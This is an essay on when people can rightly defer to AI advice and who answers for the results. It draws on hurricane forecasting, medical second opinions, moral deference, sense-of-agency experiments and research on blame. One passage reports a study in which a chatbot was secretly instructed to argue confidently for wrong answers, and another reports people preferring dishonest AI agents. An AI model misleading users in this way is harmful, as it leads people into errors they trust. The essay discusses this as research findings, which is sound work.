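Weather forecasters faced this choice in 2026. The US National Hurricane Center had started using Google DeepMind's AI weather model in 2025. WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) reported that the centre tested AI tools thoroughly before using them for operational decisions. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that by September the model had predicted that year's storm tracks more accurately than the centre's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

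Human forecasters still issued the official forecasts, using a blend of AI and conventional models. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that in early October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, said of AI models, "We don't know why they might get a forecast right." A forecaster who had dismissed the DeepMind forecast only because no one could explain it would have been ignoring the model's very good record.

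The same model did worse than the centre's blend at predicting how strong Isaias would be. Kieu (2026) explains in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity* that storms can strengthen within hours, and that AI models need more detailed data to learn this than current global datasets usually provide. In September 2026, Hurricane Polo grew from a tropical storm to the highest category in 24 hours. A forecaster therefore has much better grounds for deferring to an AI model on a hurricane's path than on its strength.

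Forecasters also have aims besides accuracy, such as consistency. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown of the hurricane centre says individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. The centre issues updates every six hours during a hurricane, and families deciding whether to leave home need advice they can act on. A steadier forecast might protect more people than a slightly more accurate one that keeps changing, though only a study of how residents respond could show this.

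These are good reasons to keep human forecasters, but they do not make the official track forecasts as accurate as the model's. If the gap persists, forecasters should rely more on the model for tracks. The centre moved in this direction in 2026, when it added DeepMind's model to some of the blends its forecasters consult.

### The machine as a second opinion

Kempt and Nagel propose a compromise for medicine. A doctor makes her own diagnosis and then consults the AI system. If the two agree, she proceeds, but if they disagree, she must ask another doctor. Kempt and Nagel call this the rule of disagreement, and they argue for it on the ground that two doctors can resolve a dispute by exchanging reasons, whereas a doctor's reasons don't affect a machine's verdict.

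They compare the machine to a colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it with him. They think the doctor should not simply adopt his view, even if he had an excellent record. This seems right if the two doctors were about equally good. If he was usually right when the two disagreed, it is less clear why she should ignore that.

In the benefits example, the rule would send 26 of 100 claims to a second caseworker. If she were as accurate as the first and made her mistakes independently, the office would decide about 93 claims correctly, compared with 90 if it always followed the tool. Two people with the same training probably misjudge some of the same kinds of claims, so the real gain would be smaller, and the office would have to pay for the extra reviews.

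In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) warn that a doctor who sees the machine's diagnosis first could work backwards from it to reach her own. One remedy they suggest is software that only responds to a diagnosis the doctor has already made.

Pozzi and colleagues test the rule on an invented patient, a 75-year-old man with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. His doctor would rather monitor him closely without drugs, partly because the patient is worried about bleeding again. Consulting another doctor could delay urgent treatment and might produce a third recommendation. Pozzi and colleagues think the doctor should not automatically defer to the system or overrule it. The system can compare the patient with many similar ones, while she knows what he has told her. The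 disagreement might lead her to reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners. A caseworker who can only suspend or continue a payment has no such intermediate option, but her office could provide one by letting her ask for a missing document first.

The rule also does nothing about the two claims in 100 that the caseworker and the tool both get wrong. Jongsma and Sand argue in *Agree to disagree* for a symmetrical burden of proof, under which a doctor must justify agreeing with the machine as well as disagreeing with it.

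### Deferring about what is right

A hurricane's track is a matter of fact, but "suspend payment" is a recommendation about what to do. Alison Hills, a philosopher who works on moral testimony, argues that adults have strong reasons not to defer about moral questions, even to someone reliable. Suppose a woman believes that eating meat is wrong only because a trusted friend told her so. She may know that it is wrong, but she does not understand why. For Hills, understanding includes the ability to explain the judgement in one's own words and reach the right answer in a slightly different case. People need this understanding to act for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others. Hills does not object to moral advice, as long as the listener weighs it and accepts it because she finds the reasons for it convincing.

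Others are more relaxed about moral deference. Karlan, in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, notes that the kind of evidence a person needs before relying on someone else may depend on whether the question is empirical or normative. He also cites Sarah McGrath, who argues that people can gain moral knowledge from others. Hills can accept this, because her objection is that deference does not give a person understanding.

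On Hills's view, the caseworker could defer to the system on how likely a claimant is to have undeclared income, but should judge for herself whether this justifies leaving him without money. If she cannot say why suspension is right in ordinary cases, she will struggle to decide the case of a claimant whose undeclared income was a gift to pay for a funeral.

A tool's track record is a much weaker reason to defer to it for moral advice than for forecasts, because it is hard to establish that a tool is morally more reliable than the decision-maker. Forecasters can compare a predicted track with where the storm went, but nobody can observe in the same way whether a suspension was too harsh. If a tool did wrong fewer people than the decision-maker does, a claimant could fairly object to being wronged so that she can learn to make moral judgments for herself.

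Officials also legitimately defer to legislators on how strict the rules should be. Hills's objection matters most where the law leaves a question to the caseworker's judgement. In those cases, as Zeiser argues, a recommendation can contain values that the caseworker has never examined.

### What a person who defers can answer for

Deferring to a machine means adopting its conclusion without judging its grounds. A person can still exercise agency in doing so, by judging when her own judgement is worse than the machine's. For example, a forecaster might trust a model about a hurricane's track but not about its intensity, because she knows the model's record on both. Michael Brennan, the director of the National Hurricane Center, says in WFTV's *Artificial intelligence enhances hurricane forecasting, says National Hurricane Center* (2026) that human forecasters are "the ones making the forecast".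 This can be true even when they adopt the model's track unchanged, provided that they have evidence for relying on it and would stop if the evidence changed.

The caseworker who rushes through her Friday approvals does not meet this condition. Her record may look the same as that of a colleague who defers for good reasons, but if the office announced that the score had a fault, the colleague would start reading the files more closely and she would not. If a manager orders his staff to follow every recommendation, the decision to defer is his and he should answer for it.

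A person who defers for good reasons can explain why she trusted the tool for this kind of question and why nothing in the file made her doubt it, but she cannot say which facts of the case justified the result. This matters little to a resident of the Florida coast, who mainly wants to know where the storm will go and how reliable the forecast is. It matters much more to the benefits claimant, who needs to know what the office suspects in order to show that it is mistaken. This is one reason why laws sometimes require officials to give reasons. Good reasons to trust the tool can therefore be enough for a forecaster, but a benefits office also needs someone who can give the claimant the grounds for the decision.

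This is a better defence of explanations than Baum and colleagues' argument from blame. The claimant needs to know the grounds for the suspension even if nobody is at fault, and even if the tool's record fully justifies the caseworker's trust in it.

### Answerability without fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that people can owe an answer for harm that was not their fault, which he calls strict moral answerability. On his account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation beforehand to guard against harm of that kind.

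Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who is driving carefully runs over a child through bad luck. Kiener thinks that the child's parents may demand an answer and that the driver must give one. He should explain what happened and how he tried to prevent it, and assure them that he takes other people's rights seriously. It may be enough for him to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. It would be callous to say that the death had nothing to do with him.

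Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement. Kiener replies with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today as planned should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. In the same way, the driver can no longer protect the child, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing. This differs from strict legal liability, under which a person may have to pay or face punishment however careful she was. On Kiener's view, the driver can avert blame by showing that he took care, but he still has to answer for the accident.

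A caseworker who defers for good reasons and wrongly stops a payment is in a similar position. She caused the harm, and her job obliges her to guard against wrongful suspensions. Kiener holds that people who actually bring about a harm are answerable for it, while those whose contribution would only have served as a backup are not. On this account, a caseworker who suspends a payment at noon owes the claimant an answer even if, unknown to her, the software would have stopped it at midnight anyway.

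Many people usually contribute to an outcome involving AI. Kiener imagines a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol's software speeds the car up because it misclassifies a brief break in the fog as a clear road, and Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan are not at fault, but both are answerable, as are the testers, regulators and designers who contributed, however little. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a responsibility gap.

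One could object that responsibility of this kind is too easy to satisfy. If dozens of people are answerable and each can do so with a sentence of regret, the claimant could collect apologies from all of them without learning why his money stopped. Kiener allows that people who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. The claimant would then know whom to call, but those people might still be unable to tell him anything useful. Strict answerability therefore cannot replace an explanation of the decision, or blame where someone was careless.

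It does rule out "the system decided" as a complete answer. It is also more demanding when a person's obligation to guard against harm is more specific. If, as Babushkina thinks, the caseworker must evaluate the score before relying on it, then a caseworker who says she did her best must also tell the claimant what she knew about the score's accuracy, whether she read his file and why she saw no reason for doubt. If she could have evaluated the score and did not, her answer will show that she was at fault after all.

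## Whether people feel that they are the ones deciding

A caseworker who tells a claimant that "the system decided" gives a poor answer, but she may be honestly reporting how the decision felt. Psychologists call the experience of causing and controlling one's actions and their effects the sense of agency. It differs from awareness of agency, which is the belief that one can accept, change or reject the advice. A caseworker can know that her override works and still feel like a bystander. An office could find out whether its staff really decide by asking them only if the feeling reliably matched the facts.

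### Ratings and time estimates

Psychologists distinguish a feeling of agency from a judgement of agency. The feeling is a background experience that people notice mainly when something goes wrong, such as when they press a switch and the light stays off. The judgement comes later, when they consider whether they caused what happened.

Researchers measure the judgement by asking people to rate it. For example, *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a paper on household robots, uses a six-item questionnaire based on an established scale. Ratings are easy to collect, but people may say what they think they ought to say.

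Many researchers measure the feeling without asking about it by using intentional binding, which Patrick Haggard and colleagues first reported in 2002. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. *Decoding time from space* describes one version of the experiment, in which participants watch a rotating pointer and report where it was when they pressed a key or heard a sound. If the key press triggers the sound about a quarter of a second later, people usually judge that the press happened later, and the sound earlier, than they do when each happens alone.

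In a quicker version, participants estimate the delay between the action and the effect in milliseconds. The researcher compares this with their estimates for movements they did not choose to make:

binding = estimated delay after an involuntary movement − estimated delay after a voluntary one

If people judge a delay to be 380 milliseconds when they press a key themselves, and 420 when somebody else pushes their finger onto it, the binding is the difference, 40 milliseconds.

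### Does binding measure agency?

In 2026 some psychologists still used binding to measure agency, as *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency* does, while others argued that it measures something else.

Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, reanalysed their own experiment, in which people in virtual reality estimated how long a light bulb took to come on. In some trials the participants pressed a key to light it. In others the experimenter pushed their finger onto the key, or they only watched an unlit bulb appear and then light up. The results favoured the view that it made no difference who moved the finger, and in both cases people judged the delay shorter than when they only watched. Participants did not intend the movements the experimenter made, so the shortening cannot have depended on intention.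 Kong and colleagues suggest that it may arise because people expect one event to cause another, or because they feel the movement in their bodies.

In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) gave 46 students in Japan a motorised arm that steered a cursor towards one of two virtual buttons. Pressing a button produced a tone after a short delay. The students did this alone, with a computer, and with another student whose arm shared control of the cursor. The computer picked a button at random and pulled the student's hand towards it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students' average rating of their own agency was 2.57 when they acted alone, 0.24 with a partner and −2.24 with the computer. Their average estimates of the delay, which were used to measure intentional binding, did not differ significantly. The students clearly felt that the computer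 had taken over, but the binding averages alone would not have shown this.

Some of Woolford and Suzuki's results support the traditional view. Among students working in pairs, the 22 who said they pressed the button intentionally showed much stronger binding than the 19 who said they did not. Woolford and Suzuki think this is because the student who leads a movement can predict it better. If so, binding would accompany the sense of agency whenever control makes events more predictable, but not when a machine makes them predictable without giving the person control.

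Binding and reported agency also differ during learning. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) found less binding as people learned, although people who perform better generally report more agency. The dispute affects what researchers can conclude when they find no binding. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* found none in a virtual-reality experiment and concluded that the participants had no implicit sense of agency, which does not follow if Kong and colleagues are right.

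Binding is therefore a poor measure of whether an official feels that she is the one deciding. It also concerns the fraction of a second after she clicks, when the recommendation has already influenced her.

### Instructing a computer to act

When a caseworker stops a payment, she clicks and other software carries out the instruction. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments on this kind of situation. In the first (35 people in the analysis), participants pressed a key, a computer voice named a direction, and a square moved that way. The movement had no consequences, so the second experiment (47 people in the analysis) turned the task into a game in which a ghost moved left or right to gain or lose ten points.

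In some rounds of the game, participants chose the direction with the arrow keys. In others, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. They estimated the delay either between their key press and the voice or between the voice and the movement. They also periodically rated, from 0 to 4, how much they had caused the ghost's movement.

On average, people underestimated the first delay by about 42 milliseconds, after a statistical adjustment for its length, but did not significantly underestimate the second. Choosing the direction made no difference to either estimate but a large difference to the ratings. Most people said they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction, and most denied it when they had pressed the space bar. Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over the computer's first response to a command but not over the final result,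 although they may later judge that they caused it. The researchers recommend designs that make users stop and think about their responsibility.

The conclusion about feeling is weaker than the one about judgement. Kong and colleagues note that an error in estimating time does not count as binding unless the researcher compares it with a suitable baseline, because people misjudge short delays for many reasons. Didion and colleagues had no condition in which participants moved involuntarily. The adjustment also makes the errors average roughly zero across the experiment, so if the error for one delay is below zero, the error for the other will tend to be above it. However, Didion and colleagues report a similar pattern without the adjustment.

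The ratings are more informative. Pressing the space bar made the ghost move, but people denied that they had caused the movement, presumably because they had no say in where the ghost went. A caseworker who clicks "approve" to release whatever the tool has chosen is in a similar position. An important difference is that the person in the experiment instructed the computer, whereas an advisory system tells the person what to do.

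### Agency over decisions

Advice affects what a person decides before she moves, so an experiment on key presses and tones may miss its effect. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) proposes measuring agency separately at three levels. Outcome-level agency is the experience of causing something in the world, such as stopping a payment. Action-level agency is the experience of starting and controlling a movement, such as a click. Decision-level agency is the experience of forming an intention and committing to it, which a person can have without moving, as when she decides to leave a claim alone.

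A person can feel a sense of agency at one level but not another. A caseworker whose manager orders her to suspend a payment may feel that she clicked and that the payment stopped because of her, but not that she made the decision. Kong cites an experiment in which people reported about as much agency when they believed their thoughts had triggered a sound as when they believed their movements had. This suggests that a sense of agency doesn't require movement, though producing a sound by thinking differs from choosing between options.

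Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of decision-level agency but leave measures of outcome-level agency unchanged. A researcher could test this by comparing choices people make alone with choices they adopt after an AI strongly recommends them. Nobody had run this comparison when Kong published the proposal in February 2026.

Two findings give reason to doubt that the ratings would fall. Most people who saw ChatGPT's moral advice in Krügel and colleagues' study said they would have judged the same way without it, and few of the cadets who changed their answers after advice said they were just following the adviser. If advice works by changing what seems right to a person, she may feel that the decision is entirely hers. Ratings of decision-level agency might then fall only when people notice and resent the advice.

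*Forced Yet Free* (Toida 2026) separates three beliefs that a person may have about a choice: that she made it, that she could have chosen something else, and that nobody steered her. A caseworker could be right about the first two and wrong about the third. The second is close to what van Inwagen thinks every deliberator must believe about her options. A questionnaire with only the question "Was it your decision?" would not distinguish between the three beliefs.

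### Six options or one

Human oversight often involves choosing from a list that software has shortened. *Don't blame me*, by Faas, Uth and colleagues, reports an experiment on how this affects people's sense of responsibility. The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each person watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled an emergency, such as a broken camera, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared. The person had up to seven seconds to select one or reject them all.

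The researchers randomly assigned people to versions with six, four, two or one selectable action. A simulated AI system had greyed out the others as unsafe. On the first nine flights, the system never removed the correct action. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash. Afterwards, people rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they were, how far they had caused what happened and how much they had known.

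People with only one selectable action felt less responsible than each of the groups with two, four or six, which did not differ significantly from one another. By the usual measure of effect size for this test, the number of options accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in people's ranked ratings of their own responsibility, 21 per cent for causation and 7 per cent for knowledge. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI's responsibility, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

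People with one option also decided faster, and they were the only group that decided more accurately. This is weak evidence about their judgement, because the only action they could select on the first nine flights was the correct one. More surprisingly, people with two options were no more accurate than people with six, although random guessing would have been right far more often with two. This is probably because the system removed the worst actions first, which people would rarely have chosen anyway.

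People in every group could also reject all the actions, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejecting everything was a pseudo-option, because it could not save the drone. If so, people who could select only one action had no meaningful choice, and their ratings matched their situation.

The results suggest that designers could remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, provided that at least two remain. But the participants were lay people watching a simulation with nothing at stake, and a professional who had signed for the drone might feel responsible even with few options. The simulated system also misled no one until the last flight. In real offices, a tool sometimes removes the right option, and the experiment does not show whether people would notice or how this would affect their sense of responsibility.

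The timing of the questionnaire is another problem. People with several options had made more mistakes on the first nine flights, so they may have felt responsible for earlier crashes they could have prevented. People with one option had much less to feel responsible for. Asking everyone about only the tenth flight would have separated the effect of having a choice from the effect of having chosen badly.

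### Soldiers, moral choices and responsibility

The sense of agency may depend on what is at stake as well as on the options. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, Salatino, Prével, Caspar and colleagues (2025) examined this with military cadets playing drone operators. In each trial, the cadets decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The researchers compared trials that posed a moral problem with two kinds that did not, and varied the AI's moral behaviour.

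The AI's behaviour influenced the cadets' moral decisions. An implicit measure of agency rose in the morally difficult trials, while the responsibility that the cadets reported fell when they worked with either of two AIs. These results are compatible, because the first compares difficult situations with easy ones and the second concerns working with an AI. A cadet could be more engaged by a hard choice and also regard the responsibility for it as shared. The fall in reported responsibility matters more for advisory systems, because it appeared with both AIs and so did not depend on one particular pattern of machine behaviour.

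### Cognitive surrender

People may also adopt a machine's answer and regard it as their own. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this cognitive surrender. They define it as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that the output overrides both intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one task, such as a calculation, and goes on reasoning with the result. Surrender resembles what this literature calls deference, but a person can defer after thinking carefully about whether to trust the machine.

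In the first of their three experiments, Shaw and Nave had 359 people answer seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that took some thought. They randomly gave 238 of these people access to ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some problems and confidently argue for the tempting wrong answer on others. These participants could choose whether to consult it and could give any answer they liked.

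People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its advice 93 per cent of the time if it was correct and 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. They solved 71 per cent of the problems on which it was set to be right, but only 31.5 per cent of those on which it was set to be wrong, compared with 46 per cent for people without the chatbot. The pattern held when people were under time pressure in the second experiment, and when they were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback in the third. The three experiments involved 1,372 people in total.

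The 80 per cent figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have made the tempting errors without it. The drop from 46 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence that bad advice displaced good reasoning. But it doesn't show how much people thought before they agreed, because someone who read the chatbot's explanation closely and found it convincing would produce the same data as someone who copied the answer.

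Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale. Some of this increase was justified, since when the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people with access to it solved roughly 51 per cent of the problems overall, compared with 46 per cent for those without it. But their confidence rose about twice as much as their success, and it did not fall significantly when more of the advice was wrong.

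Kong explicitly distinguishes confidence from the sense of agency. A caseworker can be sure that a suspension is correct because the tool recommended it, and still feel that she had nothing to do with the decision. The experiment does show that people can misjudge how well they have checked an answer. If they also came to believe that the chatbot's reasoning was their own, as Shaw and Nave think can happen, an office could not detect cognitive surrender by asking its staff whether they had thought for themselves.

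### Feeling without power, and power without feeling

On the last flight in the drone experiment, no action would have saved the drone, but a person who had chosen among several actions could think that a different choice would have. She could then feel responsible for a result she could not have changed. A caseworker who suspends a payment that the software would have stopped anyway could make the same mistake. Didion and colleagues cite gamblers who make it too, betting more when they place the bet themselves, although the odds are the same.

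Woolford and Suzuki's pairs illustrate the opposite error. The cursor always sat halfway between the two students' positions, so each had equal power to move it. Nineteen of the 41 students in the analysis still denied that they had intentionally pressed the button, mostly because a partner tended to move first. A caseworker who can override a tool may likewise feel that she only processes its decisions, because its recommendation always appears before she has formed a view.

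In the master's thesis *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, Tiebosch (2024) reviews experiments in which people felt more agency when a machine improved their performance by taking some control away from them. However, Didion and colleagues describe an experiment in which a little computer assistance preserved people's sense of agency but a lot of assistance reduced it, even when that assistance helped them reach their goals.

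Tiebosch argues that the first set of findings supports the tracking condition for meaningful human control. If people feel in control when a machine does what they intend, control may consist partly in the match between their intentions and its actions. The findings suggest that people care about more than moving the controls themselves, but the findings cannot show that the person has any power over the result. A caseworker whose tool has always agreed with her has seen her intentions fulfilled, but she will not find out whether she can stop a payment until she and the tool disagree.

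### When the feeling is good evidence

A caseworker's feeling that she is the one deciding is good evidence that she has the power to decide only if she would be unlikely to feel that way without it. Suppose an office thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a caseworker's overrides of the AI system's advice work. If 90 per cent of caseworkers whose overrides work say that the decision is theirs, and 30 per cent of those whose overrides don't work say the same, then her saying so raises the probability that hers work to 75 per cent. If 80 per cent of those whose overrides don't work would also say so, the probability rises only to 53 per cent.

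An office could estimate these percentages during training by using invented claims and secretly blocking overrides for some staff but not others. Doing this with real claims would harm someone. The results would probably depend on feedback, which the students in Douer and Meyer's study received after every choice but caseworkers rarely get.

The feeling of being the one who decides is also better evidence for some conditions of responsibility than for others. If a caseworker sincerely says that she felt free to reject a recommendation, that is strong evidence that she believed she could, and deliberation is thought to require that belief. It is weaker evidence that her override would have worked. It shows very little about whether she understood the fraud score, since Shaw and Nave's participants were confident in bad answers. It also shows very little about whether the recommendation contained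 values that she would have rejected.

A low rating is often more useful to an employer than a high one. In the drone experiment, the people with no meaningful choice felt least responsible. If caseworkers say that the system decides, the office has reason to check whether they are right. Some may say this in bad faith, especially if a supervisor asks only after a complaint.

### How an interface could manufacture the feeling

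Stage magicians use a technique called forcing to lead a spectator to a particular card while she believes that she chose it herself. Toida reports that experiments with several forcing techniques have confirmed that people still feel they chose freely. He thinks this is because the performer preserves the cues that people associate with choosing. The spectator compares the cards, reaches for one herself and sees a result that fits what she did.

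Software can supply the same cues. A screen could offer "suspend now" and "suspend after review" even if the review never changed anything, and the caseworker would still compare two options, click one and see the software carry it out. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might add such pseudo-options to keep people feeling responsible. Their experiment did not test this directly, because the choice between two or more actions made a difference on the first nine flights.

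A recommendation might itself contribute to the feeling of having decided. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, participants wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides while someone behind them put his own arms through the sleeves. The participants reported some control over the arms, particularly if they had heard each movement announced in advance. Wegner argued that people infer that they caused an event when they thought of it just beforehand and see no other obvious cause. A caseworker who reads the recommendation "suspend payment" may think of suspending the payment just before it stops, which meets the first condition. The tool is a fairly obvious alternative cause, so this effect is only a possibility, but the tool's role would be less obvious if it worked its suggestion into the summary of the file.

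People can be influenced in a choice and still be right to feel that they made it. As Toida points out, the order and layout of options affect nearly every choice, and few philosophers would conclude that nobody ever decides anything. The caseworker's feeling of agency misleads her when she would still have it without something that matters, such as a working override or the chance to see the evidence. Staff surveys about this feeling are therefore not enough to show that an office's staff are in control. The office could also ask each of them when she last rejected a recommendation, and then look up whether the claimant was paid.

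## Blaming the machine and blaming the nearest human

People can misplace the blame for a wrongful suspension in two opposite ways. A caseworker who could have prevented it may say the machine decided. Or an office may blame a caseworker who could hardly have prevented it, because her name is on the file.

### Displacing and diffusing responsibility

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people with ordinary moral standards do harm without condemning themselves. He called this moral disengagement, and two of its mechanisms concern responsibility. In displacement of responsibility, a person sees her conduct as the result of an authority's orders instead of her own choice. In diffusion of responsibility, many people each contribute a small part to a harm and none feels responsible for the whole.

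Advisory systems make it easy to displace responsibility and to diffuse it. The caseworker displaces responsibility if she treats a recommendation as an order. Responsibility diffuses if the analyst thinks he only built the score, the manager thinks he only chose the threshold, and the caseworker thinks she only clicked a button. Unlike a human superior, a fraud score cannot accept responsibility for the caseworker's decision, so displacing responsibility onto it leaves the claimant with nobody to complain to.

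A caseworker who can override a system might still say that the system made the decision. She may sincerely believe this, perhaps after reading misleading guidance. She may know it is false and use it as an excuse, or she may be in bad faith and half believe it. Someone may also have planned from the start to blame the system. For example, a manager who wants to cut spending without defending a harsher policy could buy a strict tool and attribute the suspensions to it. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) draws a related distinction, based on work by the philosopher John Danaher, between accidentally misplacing blame and deliberately manipulating it.

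As with bad faith, a caseworker's conduct can show whether she knew she had a choice. Evidence of strategic cover, such as emails about why the office chose a particular threshold, is more likely to date from before the harm.

Some experiments suggest that people use machines to do what they would rather not do openly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* reports an experiment in which people chose an agent to report die rolls for them after seeing how honestly each agent had reported before. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. In related research, people cheated more when they could give an AI system a goal or choose its training data than when they had to write explicit rules. A manager could similarly ask a supplier to "reduce losses" without telling anyone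 to suspend sound claims. But people in these experiments may simply have expected a machine to cheat more reliably, so the results don't show that they wanted to avoid blame.

### Whether a machine reduces punishment

An excuse is more tempting if it reduces punishment. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested whether people punish selfish behaviour less severely when a person or an AI has recommended it. In the experiment, 60 decision-makers could either keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some first read advice to do one or the other, written by either a person or the AI model GPT-4. Then 633 people in the US decided how much to punish each combination of advice and choice. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the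 decision-maker.

Participants spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing people who had kept everything without receiving advice. This fell by about a fifth, to 4.34, when the advice had been to keep everything, and rose to 6.12 when it had been to share. Punishment after selfish advice was almost the same whether the advice came from a person (4.35) or an AI (4.33), and the study was large enough that a true difference of more than about a third of a point is unlikely. However, participants considered selfish decision-makers more responsible when they had followed an AI than when they had followed a person.

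The leniency is hard to justify by the usual conditions of responsibility, because the decision-makers knew what each option would do and were free to choose either. Some of it may have been a reward for following advice of any kind, since participants also gave slightly more punishment to people who had shared if those people had ignored advice to be selfish. The experiment doesn't show how well following advice works as an excuse when the wrongdoer offers it, because participants learned about the advice from the researchers. Courts have not always accepted this excuse. Leib and colleagues cite lawyers whom judges fined between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice.

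A machine might give more protection from blame if it does the work itself. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Feier, Gogoll and Uhl had 149 people in Germany solve logic puzzles. Each person then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's pay. For about half of them, the substitute was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm with the same error rate. The participant whose pay was at stake could raise or lower the chooser's pay in response.

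Even after a bad outcome, people rewarded the chooser on average. She received 12.96 units if she had used the algorithm and 8.53 if she had used her own answers (p = 0.041; ten units were worth €1). With a human substitute, the figures were 8.26 and 7.29, not a significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. But they did not report a test of whether the gap of 4.43 units differs from the gap of 0.97. A rough calculation from their figures gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance. Choosers did not clearly try to exploit such a difference either, as 56 per cent delegated when the substitute was the algorithm and 46 per cent when it was a human, which was also not a significant difference.

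Kneer and Christen found that using a machine can also increase a superior's share of the blame. They asked 307 people in the US, Japan and Germany to read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot, who is human in one version and an AI system in the other, bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. On average, people rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale but below the human pilot's. They held the general more responsible if he had sent the AI, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations depending on the country. The general got less blame for the AI's crime than the human pilot got for his own, and only in this sense is it true that people partly excuse a superior who works with a machine, as Kneer and Christen also say.

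*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports that people blame one party less when they blame the other more, regardless of which one is a machine. In these studies, blame depended on who had violated a norm. Together with the results on advice, this suggests that people would judge a caseworker somewhat more leniently if she showed that the fraud score was faulty, but probably only about as leniently as if she showed that a colleague had misled her.

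### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had only limited control over it. Blaming her protects the technology, whether or not anyone planned it, because people can go on believing that the system worked and the operator failed.

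One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened as designed but jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace the lost water because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of an important water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted.

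Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". It later emerged that managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters and had told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners.

The operators did make the accident worse, and Elish does not deny it. But they acted on false information in a control room that other people had designed. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power but lacked epistemic access. Their instruments played a role similar to descriptive advice.

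Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. The *New York Times* attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake". Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly soon after a highly publicised accident. A claimant's complaint could have a similar effect on a smaller scale if it reached the caseworker's supervisor before anyone had examined the score.

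Elish's evidence consists of a few accidents and the press coverage of them, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how often. Applying the concept also requires judging how much control the operator really had. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was switched off. But the safety driver may have been streaming video, in which case some of the blame she received was fair.

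### How observers assign blame

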